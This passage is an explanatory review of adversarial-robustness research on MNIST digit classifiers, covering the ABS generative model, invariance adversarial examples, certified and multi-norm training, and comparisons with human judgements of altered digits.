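C − KL(0) − (d − ε)² / (2σ²),

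where KL(0) is the smallest possible penalty. The wrong digit can't win while its upper limit is below the correct digit's lower limit. Setting the two equal cancels the ε² terms and leaves

ε = (d − r) / 2 − σ² · ( KL(z*) − KL(0) ) / (d + r),

where z* is the latent vector of the best correct drawing. The guarantee for an image is the smallest value of ε over the nine wrong digits, or zero if that value is negative.

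The first term is half the difference between the two distances, because the most efficient attack moves the image away from the 4 and towards the 9 at once, closing the gap by up to two units for each unit of change. If the image is 4 units from the best drawing of a 4 and 6 units from the closest possible 9, an attacker must change it by at least 1 unit, minus a correction. The correction is larger for an unusual 4, which starts with a lower score.

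The guarantee averaged 0.690 over the test set for ABS, compared with 0.48 for the earlier network with 99% accuracy. This is still small by human standards, since an L2 change of 0.690 is too small to turn one pixel from black to white. A similar calculation for L-infinity gave a median guarantee of only 0.06.

These guarantees also depend on the search finding the closest drawing of a wrong digit. If it doesn't, d is too large, and so is the guarantee. Schott and colleagues repeated the calculation ten times from different random starting points and put the error at 0.005, so the search seems reliable in a space of only eight dimensions. But consistent results do not prove that it found the true minimum, so the figure is better described as a careful estimate than as a strict guarantee.

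### Results for ABS and Binary ABS

Schott and colleagues tested two versions with the same trained weights. Binary ABS first rounds every pixel to black or white, and it multiplies each digit's score by a factor between 0.96 and 1.06 to improve accuracy. Each cell below gives the median adversarial distance, followed by the robust accuracy at the budget in the first column.

| Test | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network | ABS | Binary ABS |
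|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| L2, 1.5 | 1.1 / 8% | 1.4 / 35% | 2.3 / 80% | 1.3 / 39% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 0.08 / 0% | 0.34 / 88% | 0.23 / 8% | 0.44 / 77% |
| L0, 12 pixels | 9 / 19% | 4 / 0% | 22 / 78% | 36 / 82% |

ABS did best in L2, and both versions did far better than the other networks in L0. Neither version was trained on adversarial examples, and their accuracy on ordinary digits was 0.1 percentage points lower than the undefended network's.

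ABS is weakest against L-infinity attacks, where its accuracy falls to 8% at a budget of 0.3, probably because it uses Euclidean distance. A change of 0.23 to all 784 pixels has an L2 length of 0.23 × 28 = 6.4, almost three times the L2 distance that fools ABS on half of the images. A person can ignore a faint grey pattern across the background, but for ABS the small differences add up to a large mismatch with every drawing. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which also compares distances, had a similar L-infinity median of 0.19.

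Rounding removes most such patterns and raises the median to 0.44. But it also weakens the model under L2, as it did an ordinary network. The L2 median falls from 2.3 to 1.3, slightly below that of the adversarially trained network.

Schott and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art robustness in all three norms. That is fair for ABS and Binary ABS taken together, but neither achieved it alone. If an attacker could choose the norm for each image, ABS would be at most 8% accurate and Binary ABS at most 39%. As far as anyone knows, people can tolerate both a grey background and a few stray marks.

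A median distance of 0.44 is also hard to compare with human performance. At that distance an attacker can raise black pixels to 0.44 and lower white ones to 0.56, which leaves very little contrast. A person would not keep giving the original answer after the digit became unreadable or turned into another digit, but later attacks showed that Binary ABS does.

### Were the attacks strong enough?

These distances are only as reliable as the attacks that produced them, and ABS is awkward to attack. Its output comes from a search, so an attacker can't compute the gradient in the usual way. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give ABS an unfair advantage. They ran gradient attacks that estimated the gradient by altering the input slightly and measuring how the output changed. They also ran attacks that need only the final label, and tested ABS on adversarial examples made for an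 ordinary network.

For ABS in particular, they designed the Latent Descent attack, which uses the model's own drawings as a guide:

1. Run the search and find the wrong digit with the highest score.
2. Take the best drawing of that digit.
3. Blend a very small amount of the drawing into the image.
4. Repeat until the model changes its answer.

With x_t for the image after t rounds, x̃ for the drawing and λ for the small amount blended in, one round is

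x_(t+1) = (1 − λ) · x_t + λ · x̃.

Latent Descent fooled ABS at a median L2 distance of 2.7, making it a weaker attack than the Boundary Attack (2.6) and DeepFool with estimated gradients (2.4). This may be because Latent Descent moves towards the wrong digit without deliberately moving away from the correct one. Using the best attack for each image lowered the median to 2.3.

The L2 result for ABS is more believable because the three attacks work in different ways and reached similar distances. For Binary ABS the distances varied widely, from 1.4 for DeepFool with estimated gradients to 2.6 for Latent Descent and 6.0 for the Boundary Attack, so a better attack could plausibly lower the combined figure of 1.3. The L0 results rest on only two attacks, one that adds random black and white specks and a new one, the Pointwise Attack, designed to change as few pixels as possible. The model's makers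 planned to release its weights so that others could look for stronger attacks.

### Do its mistakes make sense to people?

According to Schott and colleagues, most adversarial examples for ABS move strongly towards the perceptual boundary between the original digit and the one the model chooses. If so, ABS would come close to their standard for solving MNIST. As evidence, they showed pictures of digits picked at random, including samples from four ranges of perturbation size, which reduces the risk that they showed only the best cases. But they reported no experiment in which people judged the images, and in one caption they describe the adversarial examples only as "often" meaningful.

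In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) later formally tested how well different classifiers predict what people see. They took nine MNIST models, including ABS, and generated images on which two models disagreed. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the pixels until, for example, one model gave a high probability to 7 and a low one to 3, while the other did the reverse. At least one of the two models must be wrong about such an image, whatever people say it shows.

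The images usually looked meaningless when both models were ordinary networks. When ABS was paired with an ordinary network, the image was almost always a recognisable digit that matched ABS's label.

Thirty people then rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary test digits. For each image, they gave every digit a probability, and they could rate several digits as likely, or none. Golan and colleagues correlated each person's ratings with each model's outputs. ABS had the highest average correlation of the nine models, significantly higher than that of the adversarially trained L-infinity network.

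They also tested whether ABS did well only because it has a separate network for each digit. Ten ordinary networks, each trained to detect one digit, matched people no better than a single ordinary network did. The second-best match came from a much simpler generative method, which estimates the distribution of each digit directly from the pixels of the training images. This suggests that the advantage comes from modelling the appearance of each digit, at least on MNIST.

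The average ratings of the other participants still predicted a person's answers significantly better than any model did, including ABS. On the 100 ordinary digits, ABS predicted the ratings worse than networks trained only to separate the classes did. The experiment supports the view that ABS has more human-like boundaries between digits, but it did not use the smallest adversarial changes to real digits, so it doesn't show how many of the altered digits look ambiguous.

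### Cost and harder images

ABS needs far more computation than an ordinary network, which classifies an image in one pass. For each image, ABS scores 8,000 random drawings of each of the ten digits, or 80,000 in total, and then takes 50 gradient steps per digit, or 500 in total. Schott and colleagues said a design with one autoencoder per class does not scale efficiently to more classes or more complex data. They suggested faster and better generative models as a remedy.

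In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats and horses, ABS classified only 54% of the test images correctly, while other models had near-perfect accuracy. Photographs of cats vary in pose, lighting and background, so a decoder has to reproduce much more than the shape of a few pen strokes.

Golan and colleagues left ABS out of their own CIFAR-10 experiment for this reason. The simple pixel-based method that had come second on MNIST came last of seven. A hybrid network, trained both to separate the categories and to model the distribution of images, matched human ratings best, but on the controversial images alone it had no significant advantage over adversarially trained networks.

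## Can a classifier resist perturbations too well?

Changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* and point out that a classifier built to ignore changes of this size still answers "3". That answer is wrong, but a standard robustness test counts it as correct because it matches the label of the original image.

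A classifier resists perturbations too well when it keeps its answer although a person would change theirs. This is called an invariance failure. Most robustness research looks for sensitivity failures, in which the model changes its answer although a person would not. Training a model to avoid them can make invariance failures more common.

### Defining the two failures

Tramèr and colleagues define both failures with a labelling oracle O, an idealised judge that gives the true label of any image, or the symbol ⊥ if the image shows no recognisable digit. In experiments, a group of people replaces the oracle. Let f be the classifier, x an image that it classifies correctly, and x* an altered version with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

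- x* is a sensitivity adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ f(x).
- x* is an invariance adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x), while O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥.

The definition of a sensitivity adversarial example assumes that every change within the budget preserves the true label, so any new answer counts as a mistake, without reference to the oracle. Robust accuracy depends on the same assumption. Where it is false, a model that correctly switches from 3 to 5 gets a lower score.

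*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea of an invariance failure and set no limit on how much an image could change. The researchers built networks that can run backwards. Such a network turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, but only ten of these, one score per digit, decide the answer. The researchers combined the ten scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second but received exactly the same scores as the first.

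Tramèr and colleagues added the limit ε because the attack would otherwise be trivial. Without it, an ordinary 8 that the model misclassifies as a 3 would count as an altered version of every 3 in the dataset.

### Why the norm forces a choice

A distance measure is aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different label. Pixel norms are not aligned. For example, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and the change was no larger in L2 norm than some barely visible noise.

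For an image x with label y, the smallest change that turns it into something else is

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }.

Suppose an image of a 3 is 4 units from the nearest image of a 5, and shifting the 3 slightly to one side changes it by 7 units. A model trained to keep its answer the same for changes of up to 3 units may still misread the shifted 3, which is a sensitivity failure. Raising the limit to 7 units removes that failure but forces the model to call the 5 a 3, so no choice of limit rules out both errors.

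The conflict comes from requiring a classifier to give the same answer everywhere within a fixed distance of an image. People can read both the shifted 3 and the 5 correctly, so the conflict does not show that the two kinds of robustness are incompatible.

A better measure of distance would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a perfectly aligned one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. The proof runs in both directions:

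1. Suppose that someone has an aligned distance. Keep one example of each digit and give any new image the label of the closest example. By the definition of alignment, a new 3 is closer to the example 3 than to the other nine, so this classifier never makes a mistake.
2. Suppose instead that someone has a perfect classifier. Define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not. This distance is aligned.

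Researchers therefore can't expect to solve digit recognition by first finding the right distance. The lemma covers only perfect alignment, so an imperfect measure could still reduce the conflict if it is closer to human judgement than the pixel norms are.

### Turning one digit into another

The same five researchers had published a first version of their MNIST attack a year earlier, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. To alter as few pixels as possible, the attack works as follows:

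1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and collect the training images of all other digits, leaving out the least typical 20%.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize these images within set limits, and find the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. Suppose that it is a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5, and group them into clusters.
4. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8, which gives a set of candidates.
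5. Use a generative model to estimate how likely each candidate is as a 3, and keep a likely one that changes few pixels.

Steps 3 to 5 halved the number of changed pixels on average, because many differences between an 8 and a 3 don't affect how people read the digit. The successful examples had a median of 25 changed pixels.

The L-infinity attack is simpler. It moves every pixel by up to the budget towards an image of a digit that resembles the original, such as a 7 or a 4 when the original is a 1. Neither attack uses the model under test, so the researchers could try the same images on every model.

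### What 40 people saw

A program can't confirm that a digit has really changed, so the researchers asked 40 people. Each person classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. One of the researchers had made some of the altered digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the perturbation budget. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label.

| Images | People changed the label |
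|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, hand-made | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, hand-made | 88% |

People agreed unanimously on the labels of 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

The L0 figure of 55% is inconsistent with the other counts in the 2020 paper, which reports that people kept the original label on 34 of the 100 images and reached no consensus on 18. Together these make 107 images. In the 2019 version, Jacobsen and colleagues counted 48 changed labels at the 70% threshold, which brings the total to 100. They also counted 14 changed labels for the L-infinity attack at 0.3, although their table gives 21%. The higher figures probably include every image for which the most common answer was a new digit, even without 70% agreement.

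The success rate of the hand-made images rose from 26% to 88% when the budget increased from 0.3 to 0.4. Contrast probably explains much of the increase, because at 0.3 a new stroke is still much darker than the faded strokes of the old digit, while at 0.4 the two are closer in brightness.

### Robust models agree less often with people

Tramèr and colleagues then tested classifiers on the automatically generated examples that had changed people's answers. The first figure in each cell below is a model's robust accuracy under ordinary attacks, which counts the original label as correct. The second is the share of the automatically generated examples on which the model agreed with people.

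| Model | L0, 25 pixels | L-infinity, 0.3 | L-infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% / 80% | 0% / 33% | 0% / 51% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity 0.3 | 0% / 56% | 92% / 0% | 7% / 16% |
| ABS | 43% / 58% | 8% / 14% | 0% / 18% |
| Binary ABS | 63% / 47% | 77% / 0% | 60% / 8% |

Binary ABS has the highest robust accuracy at 0.4 and the lowest agreement with people. Its median L0 distance of 36 pixels, which looked like a strength in the tests by Schott and colleagues, is larger than the 25 pixels that were typically enough to turn one digit into another.

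The comparison with undefended networks is less reliable than the table suggests. In the 2019 version, the undefended network agreed with people on only 54% of the L0 examples and none of the L-infinity ones, which was no better than ABS. The 2020 paper used a different undefended network, a ResNet-18, and reported 80% and 33% agreement. The samples are also small. People had changed their label on 21 images at 0.3, so 33% is seven images.

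Tramèr and colleagues provided better evidence by varying only the training budget. They trained networks of the same design against L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the budget rose. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse on the changed digits than undefended ones. The harm also extended to changes larger than the training budget. A network trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% against ordinary attacks at 0.3, but it was still more prone to invariance failures at that size than an undefended network.

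### How a correct certificate can certify a wrong answer

A certificate rules out the possibility that a stronger attack will find a sensitivity failure, but it gives no protection against invariance failures. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity budget of 0.4. For 87% of test images x with label y, they could prove that

f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ 0.4.

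The certificate correctly proves that the model assigns the label y to every x′ within the budget, but y is the label of the original image x. Human-level robustness requires f(x′) = O(x′), the label of the altered image. If x is a 3 and some x′ within the budget is a 5, the certificate guarantees that the model will misclassify x′.

Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on all 100 automated examples at 0.4, including those that had not changed people's answers. It gave the original label on 96% of them. It agreed with people on 63% according to the paper's results section, and 60% according to the introduction. On the 50 hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

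If the hand-made digits are typical, the two published percentages imply that at least 87 + 88 − 100 = 75% of test digits have both a certificate and an altered version that people read as something else. The network must get that version wrong, so its true robust accuracy at 0.4 is at most 25%.

### Why ordinary accuracy does not reveal the problem

A network that treats some 5s as 3s can still do well on the test set, because MNIST contains few digits like the ones the attack produces. MNIST's makers centred and scaled every image, and a model can use regularities in these images that would not hold for handwriting in general. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of bright pixels as an example. This number is weak evidence of whether a mark is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and changes of 0.4 per pixel hardly affect it.

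They call such regularities overly robust features and show their effect in an artificial task. Each example has a true label of +1 or −1. The feature x₁ is half the label (+0.5 or −0.5), and its sign defines the right answer. A second feature, x₂, is +1 or −1. It matches the label 99% of the time in the collected data, but only slightly more than half the time in the wider world.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of x₁, and with it the right answer, but can't reverse the sign of x₂. A classifier that uses only x₂ therefore has a robust accuracy of about 99% on the collected data when measured in the usual way, but zero when its answers under attack are compared with the oracle's.

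Jacobsen and colleagues showed in 2018 that networks readily learn this kind of shortcut. They added one pixel to each MNIST image, whose position indicated the digit. An ordinary network made no errors on the training data, but when they removed the pixel from the test images, it misread 74% of them. They blamed the standard training loss, which does not reward a network for using the digit's shape once another feature predicts the label.

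### Training against both failures

Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, could make such shortcuts less useful. Researchers who know that a feature should not matter can vary it at random during training, so that it no longer predicts the label. In the artificial task, randomising x₂ would force the classifier to rely on x₁.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST by slightly rotating and shifting the digits before each L-infinity attack during training. These networks agreed with people more often on the changed digits. It also became harder to train a network to resist the attacks as the budget grew. This is desirable because a network should not keep its answer at large budgets. But networks trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended one, and the researchers concluded that augmentation was not yet enough to prevent both failures.

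Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, included invariance examples in training. They generated 500 with the published attack and had ten people label them. They tested on 100 hand-made examples from the earlier study and 100 projected gradient descent examples at 0.3.

| Training | Unaltered digits | Sensitivity examples | Invariance examples |
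|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds gave the best balance, though on each test the resulting network did worse than the one specialised for it. The labels had to come from people. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary network with the attack algorithm's labels instead, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%. The results fluctuated during training, and a single gradient attack on 100 images is a weak test of robustness.

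### What a high MNIST score means

Under the usual measure of robust accuracy, even a perfect reader would be counted wrong whenever an attacker turned one digit into another. The human study suggests that such a reader would score at most 74% to 86% at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, depending on the set of examples and the count used. At 0.4, where the hand-made changes succeeded on 88% of digits, the limit would be about 12%.

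Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 89% at a perturbation size of 0.3, but part of that score probably comes from keeping labels that were no longer right. Median adversarial distance has the same defect as a measure, because a larger distance is an improvement only until people start to change their answers.

A fairer measure would count only attacks that preserve the true label. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) defines such an error rate for linear classifiers, where the true labelling rule is known. For digits, researchers would have to ask people to label the altered images.

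### When people can no longer tell what an image shows

The definition of an invariance example excludes images that people can't label at all. Borji (2026) studied such images in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. His attack sets a minimum size for the change instead of a maximum. It adjusts the image to keep the network's loss on the original label low, and if the altered image gets closer to the original than the minimum distance, the attack moves it back out to that distance.

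In a pilot study, five people labelled altered CIFAR-10 photographs and could answer "cannot tell". Borji also tested people on photographs with random noise of the same L2 length added, and used a second network as a substitute for human readers. The table gives the percentage of images for which the people and the network each gave the original label.

| Minimum L2 change | 0 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
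| Attacked network | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| People, attack images | 85 | 63 | 37 | 8 |
| People, random noise | 85 | 50 | 44 | 5 |
| Second network, attack images | 93 | 80 | 64 | 48.5 |
| Second network, random noise | 93 | 20 | 15 | 14.5 |

The attacked network scores 100% partly because Borji kept only images to which it still gave the original label, though this removed few images because the attack nearly always succeeded. When the images were changed most, people chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time, while the network remained almost fully confident. Adversarial training did not help, since a network trained this way, with 45% robust accuracy against ordinary attacks, also gave every image its original label.

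The pilot's 260 judgements are enough to show a large gap between people and the attacked network, but too few to show whether people find the attack images easier or harder than random noise. The second network is also a poor substitute for people, since it labelled almost half of the most heavily altered photographs correctly, while people labelled 8% correctly.

That weakness matters for the MNIST result, for which Borji had no human data. The second network's accuracy on altered digits fell only from 99% to 94%, even when the L2 change reached about 11, and he concluded that the digits remained broadly recognisable. If people can read them too, the attacked network's unchanged answers were correct.

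## Has any later model reached human-level robustness on MNIST?

As of late 2026, no published model appears to meet the standard that Schott and colleagues set in 2018, which requires that a model classify at least 99% of ordinary digits correctly and that its adversarial examples also look ambiguous to people. Researchers improved on the 2018 results, mostly in 2019 and 2020, but work on robustness has since largely moved to photographs and language models. Nobody seems to have published results for the newest kinds of model on adversarially altered MNIST digits.

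### One attack for three norms

The network that Tramèr and Boneh trained against three norms read 52% of digits correctly when the attacker could choose the norm. Their training procedure ran a separate gradient attack for each norm and used the most damaging result. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, a 2019 preprint published in 2020, Maini, Wong and Kolter replaced these with a single attack called multi steepest descent:

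1. Start from the unaltered image.
2. Take a trial step for each norm. The L-infinity step moves every pixel by the same amount, the L2 step moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient, and the L1 step moves only the few pixels with the largest gradients.
3. Project each trial result back into the budget for its own norm.
4. Keep the result with the highest loss, and repeat from step 2.

Let δ_t be the change after t rounds, v_p the step for norm p, and Π_p the projection into that norm's budget. Then

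δ_(t+1) = the Π_p( δ_t + v_p ) with the highest loss.

The finished perturbation always fits one of the three budgets, but the attack can switch between norms on the way.

Maini and colleagues used the same network design as Mądry and colleagues and the same budgets as Tramèr and Boneh. Their network read 98.3% of unaltered digits correctly, but its accuracy fell to 62.7% under L-infinity attacks, 67.9% under L2 attacks, 65.0% under L1 attacks, and 58.4% when the attacker could choose the norm for each digit. They tested it on 1,000 digits with both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, and restarted most attacks from ten random points.

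Maini and colleagues reported a gain of 16 percentage points over the best earlier method, Tramèr and Boneh's, which scored 42.1% when they retrained and tested it. The original network scored 52.4%, so the gain over the published figure is only six points. The extra restarts made the attacks much more successful, which may explain part of the difference between the two scores. The older method was also hard to train well. It scored above 40% in only a tenth of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried, while multi steepest descent scored above 50% in about 40% of its runs.

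Gradient masking was again the main obstacle. Nearly all the networks in these training runs scored above 50% against gradient-based attacks alone, and a gradient-free attack caused most of the further drop. The network trained with multi steepest descent had fewer threshold filters in its first layer and was more robust.

The 58.4% should be compared with the limit of 74% to 86% for a perfect reader at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, not with 100%. The L2 result is clearer evidence of failure. An L2 budget of 2 is only enough to turn four pixels completely from black to white, since 2² = 4, yet attacks within it caused the network to misclassify 32% of digits.

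### Larger budgets

Adversarial training with an L-infinity budget above about 0.35 usually fails because the loss under attack stops falling. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban traced this to the starting weights in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020). They measured the loss along a straight line from the random starting weights to the final ones. The loss fell smoothly for small budgets but not for large ones, and without that smooth slope, good weights are hard to reach by gradient descent.

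They solved this by taking a network already trained at a budget of 0.3 and training it for five more passes through the data at 0.4. The resulting network correctly classified 98% of unaltered digits, 94% at a budget of 0.3 and 90% at 0.4. Raising the budget gradually from zero worked slightly better, giving 95% at 0.3 and 91% at 0.4. A network trained only at 0.3 scored 15% at 0.4.

Shaeiri and colleagues tested these networks only with projected gradient descent, which gives weak evidence of robustness. They also reported an accuracy of about 60% at an L2 distance of 5, but the same kind of attack had badly overstated the L2 robustness of Mądry and colleagues' network. The results are also doubtful because training seemed to succeed at budgets of 0.5 and above, where every classifier must fail. The researchers noted that this "obviously should not be possible". The apparent success means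 that the attack used in training was missing the worst changes.

Even if the score of 91% at a perturbation size of 0.4 were accurate, it would not be human-like, because hand-made changes of that size led people to read a different digit on 88% of images.

### Certified training

Certified training avoids the problem of weak attacks by training on a provable bound. One common method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel with the range of values that the attacker could give it. At a budget of 0.4, a white pixel a lies between 0.6 and 1, and a black pixel b lies between 0 and 0.4. If a unit in the first layer computes 2a − b, its output lies between 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 and 2 × 1 − 0 = 2. The method computes such ranges for every layer, up to the ten final scores. If the correct digit's range lies entirely above every other digit's range, no change within the budget can alter the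 answer.

The ranges are usually too wide to prove anything about an ordinary network, because they allow combinations of values that no single image could produce. Certified training adjusts the network's weights to keep the ranges narrow.

L-infinity guarantees improved greatly between 2018 and 2019. In 2018, the median guarantee for ABS was 0.06. A year later, Zhang and colleagues certified 87% of test digits at 0.4, but their network disagreed with people on most of the digits altered by hand.

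Most certified methods also cover only one kind of change. Maini and colleagues cite an exception, a provable defence that Croce and Hein proposed in 2019 for every L_p norm with p of at least 1. This includes L1, L2 and L-infinity, but not L0.

### The results side by side

The table gives the percentage of digits that each model classified correctly, with the budgets in brackets where they differ. "Makers" means that the researchers who built the model also ran the attacks. The last column shows whether anyone has compared the model's answers with human labels on altered or artificial digits.

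| Model | No attack | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2 | L0 or L1 | Attacker chooses norm | Attacks run by | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 98.8 | 88 | 35 (1.5) | 0 (L0, 12) | 0 | Outsiders | Yes |
| ABS, 2018 | 99.0 | 8 | 80 (1.5) | 78 (L0, 12) | At most 8 | Makers | Yes |
| Binary ABS, 2018 | 99.0 | 77 | 39 (1.5) | 82 (L0, 12) | At most 39 | Makers | Yes |
| Tramèr and Boneh, 2019 | 97.2 | 71.7 | 56.0 (2) | 62.6 (L1, 10) | 52.4 | Makers | No |
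| Maini and colleagues, 2019 | 98.3 | 62.7 | 67.9 (2) | 65.0 (L1, 10) | 58.4 | Makers | No |
| Shaeiri and colleagues, 2020 | 98 | 94 | About 60 (5) | Not tested | Not tested | Makers | No |

The rows are only roughly comparable. ABS was tested with a smaller L2 budget than the two networks trained against three norms, and its makers did not restart most of their attacks. Maini and colleagues copied the ABS scores from the 2018 paper instead of attacking the model again.

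All the later networks in the table also fail the easier half of the 2018 standard, because they classify fewer than 99% of ordinary digits correctly. ABS and Binary ABS reach 99%, but each is weak in at least one norm.

### Generative classifiers after ABS

Most later work on generative classifiers tried to make them handle harder images. *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, a doctoral thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, describes two obstacles. The first, which it calls out-of-domain reconstruction, happens when a generative model is powerful enough to draw images unlike its training data. If the decoder for 4 can also draw a convincing 9, a good match no longer shows that the image is a 4. The second is measuring how similar two images are, which matters more for photographs than for digits. The thesis reports that its methods extended robust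 classification from simple digits to structured colour images.

Other groups kept more of the standard neural-network design. According to *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (2024), Li and colleagues found that generative classifiers based on deep networks could be robust on MNIST and on a two-class set of photographs. A second group improved the approach by modelling the attacker's change as one of the causes of the image. Both methods had less than 50% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. *API-Net* points out that such models use a neural network to infer the latent vector, a weakness that ABS avoids by searching for the vector instead.

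*GAT* (2019) added detectors to an ordinary classifier. When the classifier answers "3", a second network trained for that digit checks whether the image is a real 3 or an altered image of something else, so an attacker has to fool both networks. The average L2 change needed for a successful attack on MNIST rose to 5.65, from 3.68 for the best earlier result.

These distances measure how hard it is to avoid detection, so they are not comparable with the L2 results for ABS. A system that rejects every altered digit can score well on this measure, but a person would still read the digits that remain legible. The average distance is also larger than the L2 distance of 4 at which Mądry and colleagues thought people would start to misread digits.

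ABS has had one thorough outside comparison with people, by Golan and colleagues. They also tested whether simpler changes to an ordinary network would close the gap. Training a network on many images that were not digits helped little, because it still classified patterns that were meaningless to people as digits. Features from a larger network trained on photographs did no better than ABS. A capsule network, which can redraw its input, came closer to ABS when it chose the digit whose redrawn version best matched the input. It ranked third of the nine models, behind ABS and the simple pixel-based generative method.

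### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models are now a common way to generate images. They learn to remove random noise from a picture, and many accept a label or description of what the picture should contain. Such a model can also classify:

1. Add random noise to the image.
2. For each possible label, have the model predict the noise on the assumption that the label is correct.
3. Repeat with fresh noise and average the prediction errors.
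4. Choose the label with the smallest average error.

Like ABS, this method asks which class explains the image best, but it does not need a separate model for each class.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, proved that a diffusion classifier's output can change only gradually as the image changes. To get stronger guarantees, they extended the method to images that already contain noise. With one existing diffusion model and no extra data, they certified more than 80% of CIFAR-10 photographs against L2 perturbations of up to 0.25, and more than 70% against perturbations of up to 0.5.

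These budgets are small. A CIFAR-10 image contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a change of 0.5 spread evenly alters each one by 0.5 ÷ √3,072, or about 0.009, which is just over two steps on a 256-level scale. The result still removes one of the main objections to ABS, its low accuracy on photographs.

There seem to be no comparable figures for diffusion classifiers on MNIST. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2024) compared diffusion classifiers with people on object recognition instead, and reported that their errors were unusually similar to human errors. The MNIST results for ABS make it plausible that a diffusion classifier would also have human-like boundaries between digits. They also give a reason to test its robustness in several norms, since a model that measures errors with squared differences may share ABS's weakness to small changes spread over the whole image.

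### Multimodal models

There also seems to be no published measurement of how well a current multimodal model reads MNIST digits, whether clean, altered or attacked. The nearest result is old and concerns a different task, reading house numbers in photographs. *Contrastive Alignment of Vision to Language Through Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2023) used the SVHN dataset to test small research models that match images with text. The larger ones scored below 10%, which is worse than guessing, and the smaller ones did better.

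The paper suggests that the models could not have learned the names of digits, because their training images showed only common objects. The result therefore does not predict how well a current multimodal model, trained on far more varied images and text, would do.

A full attack on a commercial model would be expensive. Its weights are usually secret, so an attacker would have to rely on its answers. The Boundary Attack originally averaged 1.2 million queries per photograph. At that rate, 1,000 images would take 1.2 billion queries, though small digits might need fewer. Models with public weights avoid this problem because researchers can calculate their gradients.

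An easier test would work for any model. Tramèr and colleagues have human labels for digits altered within fixed limits, and Golan and colleagues have human ratings of their artificial images. Researchers could show the same images to a multimodal model, let it answer "no digit" and compare its answers with the human ones. This would not find the model's worst errors, because the images weren't designed to target that model. But disagreement on images that people read consistently would show a failure.

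### Known failures and missing tests

As of 2026, no model has been shown to reach human-level robustness on MNIST. Every model in the table that was tested broadly enough to tell fell short. For diffusion classifiers and multimodal models, the evidence is missing, so they shouldn't be counted as failures, but progress on harder tasks doesn't establish that they have solved this one. It is unknown whether any existing model would pass a proper test.

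Much of this gap in the record exists because MNIST became less popular. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), shows how interests changed. It still includes an MNIST comparison at the familiar budget of 0.3, but its last part is about jailbreaking, which means using prompts to make a language model produce content it is supposed to refuse.

Declining interest does not explain the failures found in 2019 and 2020, when several groups were working on the problem and had strong reasons to report success. It also does not explain why few studies used human labels even then. Attacks and training can run automatically, but researchers have to pay people to label the altered digits. Without those labels, no experiment can show that a model is as robust as a person.

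## How robust is human vision when it is attacked?

Comparing a classifier's robustness with people's requires a human baseline, which researchers have usually assumed rather than measured. Since 2018, several groups have tested people directly, mostly with photographs. Some adversarial changes affect people, but the size of the effect depends heavily on which network produced the change, how large that change is and what question participants are asked.

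### Attacking people without a gradient

Without access to a person's gradients, an attacker could try the Boundary Attack, which needs only the person's final answers. But the attack averages 1.2 million queries per photograph, which would take about two weeks of nonstop answering at one answer per second, and a few careless answers could send the search in the wrong direction.

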